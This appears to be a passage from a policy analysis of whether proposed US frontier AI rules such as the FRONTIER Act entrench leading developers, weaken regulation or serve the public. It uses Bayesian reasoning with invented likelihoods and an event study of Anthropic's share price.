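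Evidence about motive has the same weakness. Hot Air begins its attack on Amodei's November essay by advising readers to find out where people's interests lie, then argues that his outside evaluators would be Anthropic's friends, relatives and beneficiaries. If that is true, lawmakers should let somebody else choose the evaluators, but it would not help them decide whether a developer should have to test a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

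Suppose Anthropic's lawyers and a university write bills with identical wording. The two bills would prevent the same harm and close the same number of startups. Anthropic's authorship is a reason to read its bill's definitions more carefully, since a company's lawyers know where the loopholes are. After that reading, who wrote the bill has no further bearing on how to vote.

### What each explanation predicts

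Evidence is useful if it would probably look different if the rule were captured. The table lists six such observations. Weakening capture has its own column because it would often produce the opposite of what entrenching capture would.

| What to observe | If the rule entrenches incumbents | If the industry has weakened the rule | If the rule is good governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Challengers as well as leaders; models already on sale are exempt | Few developers, or many with duties that ask little | Developers whose models could do serious harm |
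| Who wants to move the threshold | Leaders want it lower, challengers want it higher | Leaders and challengers both want it higher | Evidence about danger moves it, whoever objects |
| Whether duties track risk | Expensive duties that rarely find a danger | Duties that stop short of the most dangerous models | Duties that grow with the danger; regulators drop useless ones |
| Entry and funding after enactment | Fewer new frontier developers, and less money for them | Little change | Little lasting change |
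| Share prices on surprise news that the rule will pass | Leaders rise, covered challengers fall | Both rise, if it replaces a stricter rule | Leaders fall a little; exempt challengers hold steady or rise |
| Updates that the leaders oppose | Rare | Rare, and most updates loosen the rule | Regulators make them when the evidence supports them |

The row on moving the threshold is probably the most useful before a law passes, because companies have to state a position while the text is still open. It can still mislead, because a leading company that wants a lower threshold may sincerely think that small developers are dangerous. Lawmakers could ask whether it would accept a light duty for those developers, such as incident reporting, instead of a full audit. A company worried about safety might well accept this, while one that wanted to burden its rivals would gain much less from it.

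A healthy market for startups does not show that a law is good, since a law that required nothing would not harm startups either. Entry is also slow to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new company a year normally reaches the frontier, that newcomers arrive independently, and that a bad law would halve that rate. After three years, the chance of having seen no more than one newcomer would be about 56 per cent if the law were bad and 20 per cent if it had no effect. Someone who began with even odds between the two would then be about 74 per cent confident that the law was bad. A rise in chip prices could also have caused the shortfall.

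The evidence in the last row is the hardest for a captured regulator to fake. If an agency's test results lead it to tighten a rule for OpenAI and Google over their objections, the leading developers do not meaningfully control it. But an agency may need years to reach such a decision.

### How far should each fact move us?

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the rule is captured divided by the chance of seeing it if the rule is good governance:

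new odds = old odds × P(evidence | capture) / P(evidence | good governance).

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a rule is an attempt to entrench the leaders. One of the leaders then announces its support for the rule. The observer thinks a leader would do this 90 per cent of the time under capture and 60 per cent of the time under good governance. (All the likelihoods here are invented.) The odds become

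1 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60 per cent.

That is a small change, because plenty of leaders would support a good rule too. Then the leader opposes an exemption for challengers. The observer thinks this would happen 60 per cent of the time under capture but only 10 per cent of the time under good governance, so

1.5 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 9, which is a probability of 90 per cent.

A leading developer's opposition to the exemption is much stronger evidence of favouritism than its support for the rule, because a leading developer that didn't want to exclude anyone would rarely oppose the exemption.

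Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the observations are independent once we know which explanation is true. For example, if the rule is good governance, a leader's support for it must not make the leader any more likely to oppose the exemption. That could easily be false, because a company that supports the rule out of concern that powerful models are dangerous may oppose the exemption for the same reason. If such companies oppose the exemption 30 per cent of the time instead of 10, the second ratio falls from 6 to 2, and the final probability is 75 per cent.

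The result also depends on the starting probability. With the original numbers, an observer who starts at 20 per cent ends at 69 per cent after the same two observations. Sacks and Clark could therefore disagree about Anthropic even if they agreed on every likelihood.

The method can also count in a company's favour. Anthropic supported SB 53 and proposed an early version of its exemption. On the original numbers, a leading company would accept an exemption 40 per cent of the time under capture and 90 per cent under good governance, so acceptance lowers the probability of capture from 60 to 40 per cent. But a company that wanted a barrier might accept an exemption just to get the bill passed. If it would do so 80 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 57 per cent. Debating that number is more useful than trading accusations, because past bills could help to settle it.

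This calculation leaves out capture that weakens rules, and it treats a rule as either captured or good, though real rules can be partly both. Even a result of 90 per cent concerns only why the rule looks the way it does, so a legislator would still have to compare the rule's benefits with its costs.

### Would sincere leaders slow down without a law?

In September, Sacks challenged Amodei and Altman to slow down without waiting for a law, which was in effect a test of their sincerity. Townhall quotes him as saying that slowing down was also in their own interest, because they could be liable if a product enabled a damaging cyberattack and because customers prefer models that behave predictably.

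The usual reply is that rivals would overtake a company that slowed down alone. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that American developers are usually a few months apart at most and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If a company were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would erase about half of that lead and a second would erase nearly all the rest, and the public would soon get an equally dangerous model from another developer. A law that made both companies wait 90 days would leave the lead intact.

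A sincere leading developer has a good reason to want a law before it slows down much, and one that cares only about staying ahead has the same reason. Refusing to slow down alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a leader is sincere. A better test is whether it supports rules that would slow it more than its rivals, as Amodei says his pacing proposal would.

Sacks also assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers at the frontier, which looks doubtful. Freedom Bunker (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google ranks the last of them first on an index of coding agents. On another index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, was 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These results support the claim that others would catch up. Chinese competition also limits what an American law could do, because Chinese developers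 would not have to wait. If they are six to 12 months behind, the United States could spend some of that time on safety, but it could not slow down indefinitely without losing its lead.

Sacks and Amodei can both cite Anthropic's six-week training delay. Sacks can point out that Anthropic slowed down without a law, and Amodei can answer that the delay was expensive and that nobody else has matched it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, six weeks now bring about as much progress as 12 weeks did at the old pace.

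But the delay covers only the first stage of training one model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it has since paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. One critic on X joked that the company had missed its schedule and called the delay moral restraint. The prospectus Anthropic gave investors before its stock market listing is partial evidence against this. In it, the company disclosed in late October a postponement of more than a month to protect the new model's weights from theft. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so this explanation deserves more trust than one in a blog post would.

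The prospectus also makes the sacrifice look smaller. Anthropic had already postponed the training for most of those six weeks before Amodei presented the delay as part of pacing the frontier. A company would want to protect a model worth billions of dollars from theft even if it did not care about the public.

The next few months will provide better evidence. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If a rival released a clearly better model and Anthropic extended the delay anyway, that would be hard to explain as a strategy for staying ahead. If Anthropic resumed in January, outsiders would learn little, because the safety work might have gone well. If no rival gained ground in the meantime, Amodei's claim that a short delay is a substantial sacrifice would look weaker.

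Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe has chosen liability too, and that its strict rules start on 9 December. If liability is enough, developers should begin to hold back risky models in Europe without any regulator telling them to. But the AI Act also applies there, so it will be hard to tell which law caused a delay.

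### What Anthropic's share price can show

Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared. Investors may have expected the rules he proposed to enrich the company, but the timing alone does not show this.

Even the size of the rise needs checking. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI gives a gain of $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, to a close of $106.45. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (2026) gives a gain of 11.4 per cent to a close of $102.32. The EconoTimes article is timed at 6:27 p.m. UTC, which is 1:27 p.m. in New York and more than two hours before the market normally closes, so it probably misreported the price at that moment as the closing price.

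Economists who want to know what a piece of news did to a share price use an event study. They first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, usually from several months of daily prices. They then subtract the expected movement on the day of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return),

where a is the share's usual drift and b measures how strongly it follows the market. Finally, they compare the abnormal return with the share's ordinary daily swings. They also need to know when investors heard the news, and whether anything else happened that day.

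Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the essay, which gives five day-to-day changes, far too few to estimate a and b. The price was also volatile. According to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors, the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, fell as low as $73.85 the following week, and were back at $91.88 by the Friday before the essay. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) cites CNBC as saying that Monday brought the second double-digit gain in a row. If so, the shares had already risen by at least 10 per cent on the previous trading day, before the essay appeared.

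The timing is also unclear, and an event study would need the exact minute the essay was published. The shares opened on Monday at $96.63, so about a third of the day's gain came before regular trading began. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) says the essay appeared on Monday night, which would rule it out as a cause of the gain. But Freedom Bunker had posted reactions to it by 11:34 that morning.

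Ámbito's *Anthropic se dispara y supera los u$s110 por primera vez* attributes the rise to a recovery in technology shares and to expectations of a big announcement, since Anthropic's models had reportedly broken a high-security encryption system. Shares in cybersecurity companies also jumped that day. Palo Alto Networks rose 10.1 per cent, Cloudflare 11.8, CrowdStrike 8.3 and Okta 4.2, an average of 8.6 per cent. If the same news lifted Anthropic by that much, only about 7 percentage points of its rise remain for the essay and everything else. Cybersecurity companies are a poor comparison for an AI developer, but their gains show that something besides the essay was moving prices.

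Suppose, though, that the essay did cause the whole rise. Investors would have been reacting to a change in the chance of a law, not to the law itself. The expected effect is

change in share price = change in the law's chance of passing × effect of the law on the company's value.

Amodei's proposal had no bill text and no sponsor in Congress. If the essay raised the chance of such a law by a generous 5 percentage points, a 15.9 per cent rise would mean that the law would add

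15.9% / 0.05 = 318%

to Anthropic's value, more than quadrupling it. No plausible barrier to entry is worth that much to a company already near the front of the market.

Rivals' share prices would be more informative. If capture entrenched the leader, its shares should rise and those of challengers covered by the law should fall, whereas a law that increased public trust in AI could raise them all. But many challengers are private companies, whose value can be seen only when they raise money, and Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from other businesses.

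A surprise vote, veto or court ruling on a specific rule would be a better event to study. MetLife's 5 per cent share-price rise on the day a judge cancelled its designation comes closer, because the ruling changed the company's duties at a known moment. Several such events with the same pattern would be fairly good evidence, but one Monday in November is not enough.

### A model assessment of the FRONTIER Act

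The FRONTIER Act is a good bill to assess because outsiders can compare its three versions and see which way it changed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the first version in June. Obernolte introduced the second in July, and Trahan summarised the third in November.

The sponsors' stated aims can serve as a first definition of the public interest. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill will protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI. These aims can conflict, and critics can argue that the bill fails to achieve one or more of them.

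Whether policy moved towards the industry depends on what we compare the bill with. Developers have no such federal duties today, so every version would add to their obligations. Compared with the MONITOR Act's licences, FRONTIER is mild, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three serious bills. The bill's own history is probably the fairest comparison. Large developers had wanted Congress to override state laws since 2025. The June draft did so, but the November revision leaves stronger state laws in place. The revision also widens incident reporting, and both changes moved policy away from what the industry wanted.

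The table can then take the assessment further.

The bill's coverage fits good governance better than entrenchment. Its main duties apply to companies with large AI budgets, and the most demanding assessment applies only to the very largest. The bill also spares a developer that spends billions but has almost no revenue, which an incumbent trying to stop well-funded challengers would not want.

The July bill lowered the threshold in one respect by extending light reporting duties to every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever its revenue. If Anthropic or OpenAI had asked for this change over challengers' objections, that would be mild evidence of entrenchment. A complete assessment would need each company's written position on each threshold, which lawmakers could request.

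The duties match risk only roughly, because a developer reaches the top tier by earning and spending more rather than by building a more dangerous model. The revised bill's audits of self-improving AI are more closely tied to risk, but the audit fees would still burden the smallest covered developer most, whatever the sponsors intended.

The best evidence on industry pressure is Anthropic's own draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could have prevented stronger regulation later. If he is right, a leading company pushed for a weaker federal law. But the FRONTIER Act became stricter a month later, so Anthropic's attempt does not seem to have weakened it. The summer's incidents and the election probably mattered more than any lobbyist.

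Invented likelihoods can give a rough estimate of how strongly the decision to drop pre-emption of state law counts against weakening capture. In this example, a bill that the industry controlled would drop pre-emption 20 per cent of the time, and a bill written for the public would drop it 60 per cent of the time. If weakening capture initially had a 50 per cent probability, the change would reduce that to 25 per cent. The case for entrenching capture is weaker still, because neither the bill's coverage nor its history shows much sign of it.

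This assessment is provisional. Half the table depends on market entry, share prices and later updates, which can be assessed only after the bill passes. Obernolte has not joined the revision, so a Republican version could bring pre-emption back. The odds of capture that weakens the rules should rise if pre-emption returns without stronger duties in exchange, or if the final text lets the government act only against an imminent catastrophe, as Anthropic's draft would. Entrenchment would become more likely if the leading developers asked Congress to extend full audits to smaller ones.

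### What should regulators record from the first day?

Most studies of earlier regulations suffered from missing data or from having no unregulated firms for comparison. AI regulators can't do much about the second problem when there are only five to ten frontier developers. They can avoid the first by starting early, ideally before a law takes effect, so that there is a "before" to compare with the "after". They should collect:

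- **What each duty costs.** Every covered developer should report its staff hours and its payments to lawyers and auditors, along with its revenue and AI spending, so that nobody has to guess the burden on a challenger.
- **Training runs near the threshold.** If developers keep stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, regulators will want to know whether the law is the reason. This requires confidential reports from developers just below the threshold as well as above it.
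- **Waiting times.** A regulator that approves Google's models in ten days and a challenger's in 40 is favouring Google, perhaps without meaning to.
- **What the tests found, and what changed as a result.** An audit that has found nothing in three years may be useless, or it may be testing for the wrong thing. Nat Purser, whose institute supports audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee, so evaluators should also record which tests have stopped working.
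- **Incidents at exempt developers.** Without these reports, nobody can tell whether the threshold is too high.
- **Entry, exit and funding.** The record should include companies that planned a frontier model and gave up, with their reasons, since a list of existing companies leaves them out.
- **What customers demand.** If hospitals and banks start to require an official evaluation from every supplier, an exempt startup has lost much of its exemption.
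- **Requests to change the rules.** For each one, the regulator should publish who asked, what they wanted and what happened, including requests made in private meetings.

The last item would do most to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. It would show the connection between what a company asked for and what it got, which scholars have usually had to infer. A regulator could also count how often it tightened a rule that leading companies wanted to loosen.

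Some of these figures are trade secrets, and publishing averages would not hide them when a group contains only two or three companies. The regulator could give approved researchers access immediately and publish the figures after two years, when most of the models would be obsolete.

Somebody other than the regulator should analyse the data, since an agency is badly placed to judge whether it has been captured. In his ProMarket post, Carpenter considers inspectors general and universities. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American agencies, can investigate, but he worries that they are too busy. Universities have the expertise, but many depend on money from governments and companies. He would like the president to set clear criteria for measuring capture, perhaps as an index that scores agencies. With so few AI developers, an index might be less informative than a detailed history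 of each disputed decision, which can only be written if officials keep records.
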